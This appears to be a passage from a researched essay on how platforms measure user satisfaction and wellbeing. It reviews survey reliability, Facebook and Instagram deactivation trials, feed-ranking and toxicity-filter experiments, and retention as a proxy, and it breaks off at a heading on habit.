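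Tests published in 2026 have more detail about what happened to use of the product.

| Test | Question behind the signal | Size or length | Change in user feedback | Change in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou, in two parts of its service (Li and colleagues) | Are you satisfied with this video? | 7 days, 5.1% of traffic | Satisfied answers up 0.5–0.9%, dissatisfied answers down 0.7–1.1% | Watch time up 0.5–0.6% |
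| Facebook Reels (Meta) | Does this video match your interests? | Over 10 million users | High ratings up 5.4%, low ratings down 6.8% | Total engagement up 5.2% |
| A Meta video feed (Bakhshi and colleagues) | How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | 14 days | "Not interested" clicks down 2.6%, reported content down 1.4% | Sessions per user up 0.03% |

In all three tests, people gave better feedback and also used the product more. Surveys may help companies find better videos, which people then watch more. But companies also have good reason to launch and publicize changes that raise both ratings and watch time, and little reason to publish a test in which ratings rose and watch time fell. Tests with that result would show how much watch time a company is willing to give up for satisfaction.

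Bakhshi and colleagues also show how a company's choice of survey question can depend on its aims. They asked viewers in 18 countries whether a video was worth their time, whether it matched their interests, and how likely they were to come back for more like it. Each question received between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers. A model without survey answers predicted whether a viewer would return the next day with 78% accuracy. Adding answers to the question about coming back raised this to 83%, while the other two questions made no significant difference.

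This makes the question about returning the best choice for a company that wants people to return, but not necessarily the best measure of whether the video did them any good. The two-hour viewer might well have answered "very likely", and did come back. The result also doesn't rule out using the other questions to improve retention. Meta reports that the Reels signal, which comes from a question about interests, did so. One person's answer may do little to predict whether that person returns tomorrow, but a feed that uses thousands of such answers to choose better videos can still bring more people back.

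### What Twitter users said they wanted

Company tests rarely show how a feed would look if it followed what users asked for. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied this question in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US Twitter users through an online crowd-work site and had them install a browser extension. The extension covered the page while it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

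Overall, people liked the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose slightly better than the most recent tweets (by 0.06 SD), but for political tweets they preferred the most recent ones (by 0.18 SD). The political tweets the algorithm chose were also much angrier (by 0.75 SD). Yet people used Twitter more with the algorithm, so a company looking only at usage would have thought it was doing well.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. They scored each tweet 1 if the reader wanted it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want it, then kept each person's ten highest-scoring tweets. The resulting feeds were happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But this came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about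 the same.

A variation mostly avoided this. When two tweets had the same score, it ranked the one less hostile to the other side higher instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. The tie-break adds a judgment about hostility that users hadn't made, much as YouTube does with flat-Earth videos.

The simulation has several limitations. Nobody used the new feed, and the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm. A platform could draw on many more, including civil tweets from the other political side that people might be glad to see. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The simulation used people's real answers, whereas a platform would have to predict them. With a correlation of around 0.2 between predictions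 and answers, both the benefits and the side effect would probably be smaller.

### Satisfaction now and regret later

A survey answer about a single tweet or video records what someone thinks at that moment. Regret comes later and is often about the whole evening. Arab News reported that YouTube used surveys to promote videos that people would rank among the best they had watched recently, hoping to prevent the bad feelings people have after hours of uninspired viewing. This should help people who regret watching dull videos, but not those who enjoyed every video and regret spending two hours watching.

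Mozilla's RegretsReporter project asks volunteers about YouTube recommendations they wish they hadn't received. In one experiment, Mozilla gave volunteers a "Stop Recommending" button and randomly assigned them to five groups. Pressing the button sent YouTube a different kind of negative feedback for each of four groups and nothing for the fifth. The feedback had only a small effect on unwanted recommendations. If that is right, people who regret particular videos can't do much about it with YouTube's own controls. Someone who regrets spending two hours on YouTube, but doesn't regret any particular video, would have had no reason to press the button.

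A session-level survey at the start of the next visit could catch that kind of regret, but the answer would be hard to use because it would cover all 360 videos at once. The company could train a model to predict regret from the length of the visit and the time of night, and subtract the prediction from each video's score. But if the viewer regrets staying up and not any particular video, every candidate will lose the same amount and the order won't change.

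YouTube's learned ranking function assigns a value to leaving, but it counts only the satisfaction that the user later gets from YouTube. When Wu and colleagues set this value to zero, satisfaction from recommendations on the watch page rose 0.2%, but satisfaction across YouTube fell 0.46%. Eight hours of sleep would count only if it led to more satisfying viewing afterward. To act on the two-hour viewer's regret, a company would have to change something other than the order of the videos, for example by turning off autoplay at eleven or asking whether the viewer wants to stop.

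## Whether survey answers measure wellbeing

A company that turns off autoplay at 11 p.m. because viewers say they regret staying up late is trusting their answers. Researchers usually judge survey questions by their validity and reliability. A question is valid if the answers track what the researcher wants to know about, and reliable if the same person would answer the same way again in the same circumstances. A question about shoe size would be very reliable, but it would not be a valid measure of wellbeing.

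Low reliability makes real relationships look weaker than they are. The loss follows a formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability ranges from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no random error). Suppose regret over late nights has a true correlation of 0.40 with poor sleep. If the regret question has a reliability of 0.5 and the sleep measure 0.8, researchers will see a correlation of 0.40 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.25. They may well conclude that regret and poor sleep are only weakly related.

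This weakening, called attenuation, also appears in real data. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, twice about a year apart. Heavier use was associated with lower wellbeing. When the researchers added random noise to their measure of use, the association shrank toward zero but stayed negative.

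The formula assumes that errors are random. If people in a low mood exaggerate both their regret and their lack of sleep, the two errors are correlated, and the observed correlation can be higher than the true one.

### One question or twenty

Researchers usually make a measure more reliable by asking several questions and averaging the answers, so that random errors partly cancel. Zhang and colleagues measured wellbeing with six statements from the Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving, a longer psychological questionnaire. People rated their agreement with statements such as "I am satisfied with my life" and "I feel lonely" from 1 to 7. The six statements had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.88, which estimates reliability from how strongly the answers to different statements correlate. By a standard formula, a single statement of the same quality would have a reliability of about 0.55. If wellbeing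 had a true correlation of 0.40 with something measured perfectly, researchers would expect to observe a correlation of about 0.38 with all six statements and 0.30 with one.

A scale can have a high alpha without being valid. A person's six answers can agree because they are in a bad mood and rate everything low. So before calling a scale validated, researchers also check it against other evidence, such as whether people who score as lonely have fewer close friends.

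The UCLA Loneliness Scale is a validated 20-item scale, but chatbot studies often use only some of the items. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) used all 20. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, used eight items with four possible answers each. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025) used four items with five possible answers each, and Zhang and colleagues used only one statement about loneliness. Short versions take less effort to answer, but evidence that the full scale is valid doesn't automatically apply to a four-item version, and the scores from these studies are hard to compare.

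A question inside an app, such as Kuaishou's about whether a viewer is satisfied with a video, has usually been tested much less. But the viewer answers while still watching the video, and a large platform collects enough answers for random errors to average out when it compares two versions of a feed. One question may be enough to find out whether people liked the video. It is a poor measure of wellbeing, though, because averaging thousands of answers doesn't correct for asking about something else.

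### How the asking changes the answer

Small changes in wording can change survey answers a lot. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop often found significant differences between asking whether a post makes the user angry and asking whether it would make people angry. Researchers sometimes ask the indirect question because people are reluctant to admit things about themselves. But someone who never gets angry online may still expect others to, so answers to the indirect question could mislead a company interested in the user's own wellbeing.

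Ratings also tend to cluster at the top of the scale. Several participants said it was hard to get anything but a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, partly because "worth your time" is a low bar. If nearly every video gets a 4 or 5, the survey can't distinguish decent videos from excellent ones. At one point YouTube offered mostly superlatives, with choices from "not good" through "very good" to "absolutely outstanding".

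The people who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. OpenAI offered its survey in a pop-up that people could ignore, and showed it only on the web, although the voice feature under study had first come out only on phones. Randomly choosing whom to ask doesn't solve this if most people close the pop-up.

Dropping out causes a similar problem. Of the 1,182 people in Zhang and colleagues' first survey, 439 answered the second, mostly because people had left the recruitment site. People who were happier or used chatbots more intensively at the start were less likely to return. Average agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the second average covers only those who came back, so some of the drop may reflect who returned. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their models for each person's estimated chance of returning, but they acknowledge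 that this can't correct for differences they didn't measure.

The period a survey question covers matters most when the question is about feelings. The OECD (2025), an organization of mostly wealthy countries, advises national statistics offices to ask about feelings over the past 24 hours or less. When asked about longer periods, people may misremember or report how they feel in general. Momentary sampling, in which a phone prompts people at random times to report their current feelings, barely relies on memory, but it interrupts people, and someone absorbed in a film may ignore the prompt. Longer periods are better for some purposes, such as screening for depression. Almost everyone is sad at some point in a day, so screening questionnaires ask about the past two or four weeks to find sadness that persists.

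What comes just before a question can also affect the answer. The OECD recommends putting wellbeing questions near the start of a survey, and never right after questions about income, politics or discrimination. An app that shows someone a video about a war and then asks how their day is going seems likely to have the same problem.

People may also shade their answers toward what they think the researcher hopes to hear. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned people to talk daily with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games, and asked both groups how the activity had affected their relationships with family and friends. Shaded answers would distort the comparison only if one group shaded them more than the other. That could happen here, because it is easier to guess why someone is asking that question about a chatbot than about a word game, and researchers can't hide from people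 which activity they are doing.

Survey answers are also hard to compare across languages. Labels such as "somewhat satisfied" are hard to translate consistently, so the OECD prefers a 0 to 10 scale with words only at the two ends. It also recommends translating questions back into the original language as a check. Even a perfectly translated survey can miss part of wellbeing, because the usual questions cover calm and other quiet pleasant feelings rather poorly, and some cultures may value those more than excitement. An app company that finds lower scores in one country can't be sure whether people there like the product less or use the scale differently.

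### Remembered minutes and logged minutes

Researchers can rarely check answers about feelings against a more reliable measure. They can check answers about time, because phones and platforms keep logs, and the results are fairly discouraging. *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* compared reported and logged use for 319 students. The students reported about 146 minutes of social media a day, while their phones logged 102. Women's reports averaged 53% above their logs and men's 25%, so self-reports would also distort a comparison between men and women.

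*Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) found that about 60% of TikTok users had logged times within the range they reported, allowing a margin of 25%, and nearly everyone else guessed too high. The meta-analysis cited in *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* used a much stricter margin and found that fewer than 10% of people's estimates of screen time came within 5% of the logged time.

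Studies that link heavy screen time to low wellbeing have typically relied on people's own estimates of their screen time, while studies that use logs tend to find little or no correlation. Random errors in the estimates can't explain this difference, because they would weaken the correlation. So the errors are probably related to wellbeing itself. *Problematic Smartphone Usage in Singaporean University Students* cites earlier research in which people whose estimates were further from their logs also reported more depression and loneliness and lower life satisfaction.

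Suppose everyone spends 100 minutes a day on an app, but unhappy people remember spending 150 and happy people 110. A survey would then wrongly suggest that unhappy people use the app much more.

People recall their social media use more accurately over a recent, definite period. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* tracked the phones of 495 adolescents, who averaged 1.64 hours of social media a day. When asked afterward about the tracked period, they reported 1.63 hours a day, but they estimated 1.44 for the past year. Only the past-year estimate was correlated with internalizing symptoms, such as anxiety and low mood, and the correlation was tiny.

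People may report their feelings more accurately than their screen time, since someone who feels lonely is in a better position to know it than to know how many minutes they spent on Instagram. But to say how they have felt over the past month, they have to add up many half-forgotten moments, as they do when estimating minutes, and their mood that day may affect the answer.

### Old scales and new companions

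Chatbots make some familiar survey questions ambiguous. Researchers who use the UCLA items ask how often people feel that they lack companionship. Two people who spend every evening with a chatbot and see no friends could give opposite answers if only one of them counts the chatbot as a companion. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in their social support item, which refers to "people who give me support and encouragement". Their loneliness item is still ambiguous, so a chatbot could improve the loneliness part of the wellbeing score without changing the social support part.

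Scales designed for social media need more work before they suit chatbots. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) adapted a scale for how intensively people use Facebook. One item became the number of chatbots with which the user feels able to discuss private matters. Counting friends makes sense on a social network, but someone devoted to a single chatbot would score lower on this item than someone who feels able to confide in nine but chats little with each. The researchers tested whether time spent and emotional connection formed two separate measures and settled on one, with an alpha of 0.86. That supports combining the items, but it doesn't show that they measure the kind of involvement that might harm someone.

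Zhang and colleagues first asked people to pick one main reason for using Character.AI, such as companionship or entertainment. Many had several, so the second survey asked people to rate each reason separately. The new question is better, but its answers cannot be compared directly with the earlier ones.

### Reading satisfaction from the conversation

Few people answer surveys, so developers want to infer satisfaction from what users type. *BoRP* (2026) reads a satisfaction score from a language model's internal activity instead of asking the model for a written judgment, and reports an agreement of 0.80 with human labels, where 1 is perfect. How much this agreement shows about users' satisfaction depends on who supplied the labels. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), an AI model scored how satisfied programmers were with a chatbot's answers, and the researchers then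 reviewed the scores by hand, looking for signs such as thanks or complaints. This review checks the scores against another reader's impression, and programmers who give up without comment leave no such signs.

Agreement with AI judges is much lower when users rate the answers themselves. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses scores that 90 people gave to 6,474 chatbot answers about recipes, gifts, travel and learning new skills. Scores from AI judges that saw only the conversation correlated with the users' scores at 0.13 to 0.21. One platform reported a similar correlation, 0.2, between its predictions and survey answers about posts.

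Giving the judge a summary of the user's past ratings raised the correlation to 0.36. But reusing the score the user gave a similar earlier answer reached 0.33, so much of the gain may come from learning which users rate generously. Noise in users' ratings also limits how well any judge can do. If those ratings had a reliability of 0.5, even a judge that knew each user's true satisfaction would reach a correlation of only about 0.71.

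Dissatisfaction is also hard to detect from the user's next message. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers that disappointed them. About 17.8% of the users' messages followed such an answer, so random guessing would have a precision of 17.8%. The best methods reached about 33%. Some methods did much better when they could compare a message with the same user's previous one. In one example, a person who had asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop replied only "SHORTER", which is very little evidence of dissatisfaction without the earlier message.

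Human readers don't necessarily judge interactions more reliably. *How People Use ChatGPT*, an OpenAI study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), used a classifier to rate the quality of interactions. According to a critical commentary by Thoughtful Technologist, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, the validation used only 149 conversations, and human annotators agreed with one another at 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance. Yet National Review quotes the study's finding that messages asking for information or advice were rated more highly than messages asking ChatGPT to do a task, both by the classifier and in direct user feedback. A classifier that is often wrong about single conversations may still rank large groups correctly, as long as its errors don't favor one group.

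Phang and colleagues built classifiers for signs of distress, such as loneliness and dependence, and compared the results with survey answers from about 400 frequent users of ChatGPT's voice feature. The classifiers flagged more conversations from people who considered ChatGPT a friend. That supports using the classifiers to compare groups.

Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, tried to identify individuals with depression symptoms from their chat histories. They linked 187,093 conversations to 766 people's answers to a standard depression questionnaire. People with at least moderate symptoms had more conversations about mental health (5.7% against 3.1%) and used ChatGPT more between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. But when the best model compared one random person from each group, it ranked them correctly only 59% of the time.

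Of the people the model flagged, 34% had such symptoms, compared with about 25% of the whole sample, and it missed roughly half of the people who had them. That means it flagged about 280 of the 766 people, about 95 of them correctly. The errors may be partly because the questionnaire covers two weeks, while many of the histories cover months. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the model is far too weak for screening. If a company sent a crisis message to everyone the model flagged, most of the messages would go to people without such symptoms.

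### Broad questions and narrow ones

Sceptics have good reason to doubt that companies can use wellbeing surveys to guide their decisions. The answers are noisy, and some of the errors depend on mood. An internal Facebook document from 2020 described measures of users' sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Cunningham and colleagues report that even large changes to ranking typically move broad measures, such as general wellbeing, by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months.

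Noise alone can't explain results that small, though. Random error multiplies an effect measured in standard deviations by the square root of the measure's reliability. For a true effect of 0.20 SD to appear as 0.05 SD, the reliability would have to be about 0.06, and even a single question is usually far more reliable than that. So either these changes do little to people's wellbeing within a few months, or the questions miss the parts of wellbeing that change.

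The best reply to the sceptics is to ask more specific questions. One platform at the workshop reported that "a narrow scope works". It could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but found it quite difficult to increase general wellbeing. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2% and general wellbeing didn't change. In another Instagram test, people reported bullying just as often after recent product changes, but said it was less severe. Specific questions have an advantage because people have to remember only one kind of event over a short period, and the product has some control over whether it happens.

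A product change can improve the answers to a narrow survey question without making anyone better off. If a company strengthens its nudity filter, for example, fewer people will say they saw nudity. A narrow question is most useful when it is about something that is bad for people on nearly any theory of wellbeing, such as bullying. Fewer reports of bullying are good news even if life satisfaction stays the same.

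Such a question is harder to find for companion chatbots, because people disagree about whether an evening spent with one is a loss. Zhang and colleagues asked how much time per day people had spent with others in person over the past week. This wording gives respondents less room to decide whether a chatbot counts as company, but they have to estimate minutes, which people tend to get wrong.

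## What changing or leaving a feed does to wellbeing

Even noisy survey answers can show whether a product affects wellbeing, if researchers give the product to people at random and survey enough of them. The effect is the difference between how someone's life goes with the product and how it would have gone otherwise, so its size and even its direction depend on the alternative. For the two-hour viewer, the alternative might be deleting the video app, and the effect then depends a lot on whether the viewer sleeps, calls a friend or opens another app. It might also be the same app with the videos in a different order, or with one kind of video removed. Researchers have tested all of these changes on social media, and the results are not fully consistent.

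### Leaving the platform

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 Facebook users before the 2018 US midterm elections and asked how much money each would need to deactivate their account for four weeks. They kept the 61% who wanted less than $102 and paid a random group of them to deactivate. That group had 580 people and the comparison group had 1,081, according to *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020).

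Deactivating Facebook freed about an hour a day, and people spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. An index of wellbeing, which included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, improved by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the exact middle to about the 54th percentile. Psychological treatments such as self-help therapy typically have effects two and a half to four times as large. People who deactivated also learned less about the news, and several weeks after the experiment they were still using the Facebook app about 22% less than the comparison group.

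About 80% of the people who deactivated Facebook agreed that doing so had been good for them. Yet the median user had wanted $100 to give it up for four weeks, and a month away lowered the amount people asked for to stay off another four weeks by at most 14%. The survey answers suggest they were slightly better off without Facebook, while the prices suggest it is worth a great deal to them. Allcott and colleagues don't claim to know which is the better guide to people's welfare. The trial also left out everyone who wanted $102 or more, who may have had more to lose by leaving.

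*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, run before the 2020 presidential election. Outside academics worked with Meta researchers but had the final say over the analysis. The study covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. A random 27% were paid $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest were paid $25 to stay off it for one. Since both groups had to leave, both knew the study was about leaving, which made it less likely that one group would bias its answers more than the other.

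Afterward the researchers asked how much of the past four weeks people had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The long absence improved the combined score by 0.060 SD for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram. The Instagram result is less certain because it is not statistically significant after correcting for the study's 61 outcomes. Both figures may be slightly too low because the survey stayed open for two weeks after people got their accounts back, so those who answered late were partly describing life with the app again.

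Phone logs showed that most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, went to other apps. The Instagram figure is therefore closer to the effect of switching to other apps than to that of going offline. Researchers have since used the same design to study chatbots, as in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), whose title states the main result.

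### Changing the ranking

Few companies want their users to leave, so evidence about changes to the feed itself is more useful to them. The largest case on record is Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions", which showed no effect on general wellbeing in the six-month holdout survey. The survey had 100,000 respondents, so Facebook would probably have detected a difference of about 0.02 SD if half of them were in the holdout, or about 0.03 SD if only a tenth were. The new ranking therefore very likely improved the average user's answers less than leaving Facebook did in either trial. Cunningham and colleagues do report, from internal documents, that the number of people giving the highest level of satisfaction with the product rose by 0.5%.

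A null result is much less informative when the change is small, as with Instagram's hidden like counts, which cut reports of negative social comparison by only 2%. If 20% of users normally report such comparisons, a 2% cut lowers that to 19.6%, or four fewer users in a thousand. If each of those four gained half a standard deviation of wellbeing, the average over all users would rise by 0.002 SD, and Instagram would need about four million people in each group to detect it reliably. Hiding likes may well have helped a few people a lot without a detectable change in surveys of general wellbeing.

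Outside researchers have tested feed rankings that no platform offers. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested three entries from a contest for algorithms meant to reduce political hostility, plus two of the researchers' own. One algorithm moved constructive posts up the feed, and another also moved insults and outrage down. The other three inserted posts: news from 95 reliable outlets, political posts likely to interest both parties, and posts that contradicted party stereotypes. A browser extension applied the algorithms to the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of the 9,386 participants, except for a random group that kept their ordinary feeds. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election, but people had used the new feeds for only about three or four months by the final survey.

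Stray and colleagues measured wellbeing with the WHO-5, a questionnaire in which people rate five statements about the past two weeks, such as "I have felt calm and relaxed". Across all five algorithms, the effect was −0.003 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.04 SD. No single algorithm changed wellbeing by more than 0.016 SD. The study would probably have detected an effect as large as that of leaving Facebook, but it could easily have missed one half that size.

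The new feeds made people's experience of the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 SD on an index of four questions. The researchers asked whether people had recently had a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something bad for the world. The index mixes good and bad experiences, so a lower score could mean fewer good ones, more bad ones or both. Most of the drop came from the feeds with added news (−0.068 SD) and with posts against stereotypes (−0.064 SD). *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's newsletter post, suggests that this may be because the team didn't have a proper cycle of user testing, or because reading more about the other party is "just kind of a downer".

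The algorithms' main purpose was to reduce hostility between the parties, and they did so by 0.027 SD. Time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell by similar amounts. A feed can apparently reduce political hostility slightly while being slightly less pleasant to read.

### Hiding toxic posts

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) found that hiding toxic content from people's feeds left them worse off. The study used a browser extension that estimated the share of human raters who would call each post or comment on Facebook, X and Reddit toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to drive someone out of a conversation. For a random 60% of participants, the extension hid anything with an estimated share above a third. For another 20% it hid a similar amount of content at random, and for the last 20%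 it hid nothing. One of the two versions of the filter also hid posts that treated a group as inferior or less than human, and both versions had similar effects.

The filter removed almost all toxic content, which made up 7.75% of what people in the comparison groups saw and 0.05% of what people with the filter saw. But after six weeks, people with the filter had more symptoms of anxiety and depression on standard questionnaires, by 0.15 SD. Anxiety rose by 0.7 points on a 21-point scale, and depression by 1.0 on a 27-point scale. The share of people above the usual cutoff for moderate symptoms on either scale rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding posts at random had no detectable effect compared with hiding nothing, so gaps in the feed don't explain the result.

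Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter made people lonelier, and loneliness did rise, by 0.34 SD. Someone who never sees a cousin's furious, insulting rant about the school board, for example, is spared the insults but might not find out that the cousin is upset or that anyone else cares about the school board. The harm was also greater for people whose feeds had more posts from ordinary acquaintances, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where people mostly follow topics. The researchers also suspected that people feel better about themselves when they see others behave badly, but the evidence for that didn't hold up after correcting for the number of outcomes.

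The loneliness explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the main result. The researchers added the loneliness questions after seeing that the first wave of participants had got worse, so the 0.34 SD comes from the second wave alone. Including the first wave's answers from a later survey lowers the estimate to 0.21 SD. The researchers also mistakenly left out one of the three questions on the loneliness scale. Participants weren't randomly assigned to have more acquaintances in their feeds, so those who had more may differ in other ways.

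The main result also calls for caution. The researchers planned for about 2,578 participants, enrolled 1,394, and based their estimate on the 664 who used the extension and finished the six-week survey. The confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.25 SD. Statistically significant estimates from small trials are often too high, and this one is large for what the filter did. The harm from hiding about 8% of posts seems to have been more than twice the benefit of six weeks away from Facebook. A true effect near the bottom of the range seems more plausible.

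Other trials of hostile content had different results. One algorithm in the Ranking Challenge moved toxic posts down for 1,400 people over several months, and their wellbeing score changed by 0.003 SD. That algorithm also promoted constructive posts, and it left the toxic ones in the feed for anyone who scrolled far enough, so the two results can both be right. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes experiments that moved hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds. The experiments involved 1,256 people over 10 days, according to *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024). People felt less angry and sad while reading when they saw fewer of these posts, and angrier and sadder when they saw more, but neither change had a significant effect on their emotions afterward. A company that asked about mood only in the feed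 would have concluded that less hostility is better for users.

The toxicity trial is a good reason to distrust intuitive stand-ins for wellbeing. A team that measured success by the share of toxic posts would have recorded an almost complete success while its users became more anxious. The result doesn't show that hiding toxic posts is a mistake, because the trial measured only the people reading the feeds, not the people being insulted or any violence that hateful posts encourage. It also covered only desktop browsers over a few months. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues still favor moderation, but suggest that platforms put warnings on toxic posts and let users decide whether to look, or treat posts from acquaintances more leniently.

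### What small effects leave open

| Change | People | Length | Measure | Effect (plus is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving Facebook, 2018 | 1,661 | 4 weeks | Wellbeing index | +0.09 SD |
| Leaving Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 | 6 weeks against 1 | Happiness, depression, anxiety | +0.060 SD |
| Leaving Instagram, 2020 | 15,585 | 6 weeks against 1 | Happiness, depression, anxiety | +0.041 SD |
| Facebook's new ranking, 2018 | 100,000 | 6 months | General wellbeing | No difference |
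| Five experimental rankings, 2024–25 | 9,386 | 6 months | WHO-5 | −0.003 SD |
| Hiding toxic posts, 2024–25 | 664 | 6 weeks | Anxiety and depression symptoms | −0.15 SD |

People who think social media is mostly harmless can point to how small most of these effects are. The results are good evidence against large effects on the average user over a few weeks or months. Even leaving Facebook altogether improved wellbeing by less than 0.1 SD, so it would be surprising if a modest change to the ranking improved it more.

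The trials are short, though. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that users take about three months to adjust to a change in a platform, so a trial of four or six weeks may mostly measure the adjustment. This could push the results either way. Someone who leaves Facebook may enjoy the novelty and then slip into another app, or may miss their friends for a month and then start phoning them. Harms that build up over years, such as a slow loss of friendships, would hardly show up.

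These trials also change or remove the feed only for scattered individuals, while everyone around them carries on as before. Suppose a student would rate their life 7 out of 10 if the whole class used Facebook, 5 if only the student left and missed invitations, and 8 if the whole class left and made plans some other way. The student would want to be paid to leave while the others stayed, but would be better off if nobody used Facebook. An experiment that pays individuals to leave can measure the drop from 7 to 5, but not the rise from 7 to 8. The example exaggerates, because people who left alone in the real trials reported doing slightly better. But missing out on what others still do on Facebook would help explain why people who say leaving was good for them still want $100 to do it.

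Spillovers can also make an individual trial look too favorable. Someone who leaves while their friends stay can still get news and invitations through them, which wouldn't be possible if everyone left.

The same problem affects experiments on ranking and content. In the toxicity trial, the cousin didn't know that some readers couldn't see the rant, so had no reason to write it differently. If Facebook hid such posts from everyone, the cousin might learn to complain about the school board without the insults, and readers would see those complaints. Or the cousin might stop posting. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have larger effects than their experiment did, because creators would adapt to what the new ranking rewards. Larger effects on political hostility seem likely, but it is less clear that the change would improve anyone's wellbeing.

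Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006, a whole campus at a time, and Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used the staggered dates to estimate its effect on students. Mental health worsened by 0.085 SD, which is close to what individuals gained by leaving in 2018. The match may well be a coincidence, because Facebook in those years had no news feed and its users were all students. It is therefore only weak evidence that spillovers between users matter little.

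## Long-term satisfaction and the measures that stand in for it

A company usually decides within a week or two whether to launch a feature, but many of the effects that matter to its users take much longer to appear. Ideally, the company would know how the feature affects long-term satisfaction, meaning a user's own judgment, after months or years, of whether the product has been worth having.

### Why it is hard to optimize

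People's answers about their long-term satisfaction arrive long after the decisions they should inform. Few people answer, and a company can hardly survey those who have quit. Even a clear answer is hard to attribute to any one cause. If someone watches two hours of videos a night for a month, their one rating of the app would cover 10,800 videos. The developer of a chat assistant has the same problem with a user who has asked hundreds of questions and feels, a year later, that their own writing has got worse. As Denton and colleagues point out, people use AI alongside everything else in their lives, so the change may have nothing to do with the assistant.

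Return visits to saved items can sometimes help measure long-term satisfaction. On Pinterest, people save images and links, called Pins, to their own profiles. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company credits a Pin with a return visit only if the person saved it and later went back to it on their profile. If someone saves a pair of shoes on Monday, looks at other things all week and taps on the saved shoes on Saturday, only the shoes get credit. Pinterest counts taps within a week of saving, plus views on the same day, because interest fades fast. About 4.7% of saved Pins get a tap on the first day, and only 0.3% do nine days later. Engineers trained the ranking model to predict which Pins a person would save and go back to, and added the prediction to the value function. In a two-month A/B test with 24 million users, the number of active users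 rose by 0.1%.

This works because saving a Pin creates a record that links one visit to the next. No such record links the two-hour viewer's return on Tuesday to a particular video from Monday. Pinterest never asked people whether they were satisfied. Jiang and colleagues treat a return to a saved Pin as a sign of satisfaction, which is plausible for a ramen recipe, but many companies make the same inference from any return visit.

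### The argument for retention

OpenAI, for example, treats people's return visits to ChatGPT as a sign that it is useful. The reasoning behind this is roughly:

1. People tend to return to what benefits them and to drop what doesn't.
2. They return freely, and they know the product from experience.
3. So a change that brings more people back has probably benefited them.

Retention has advantages over clicks and time spent as a measure of satisfaction. A misleading title can win a click, but the annoyed viewer may not come back. A company can also track retention for all users without surveying them.

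Longer tests have also reversed the results of shorter ones. At Facebook, removing quality terms raised activity after a month but lowered it after two years, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the terms against clickbait and ad-filled sites mattered most. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of a holdout group. The two-year result comes from a journalist's book and the YouTube one from a quotation in another book, and neither source gives much detail about the experiment. But the results are consistent with what people at several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues, that many kinds of quality term raise retention in the long run.

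So a company that cares about retention has good reason to be patient. Whether this serves its users depends on whether they return freely and knowingly.

### Habit and self-control

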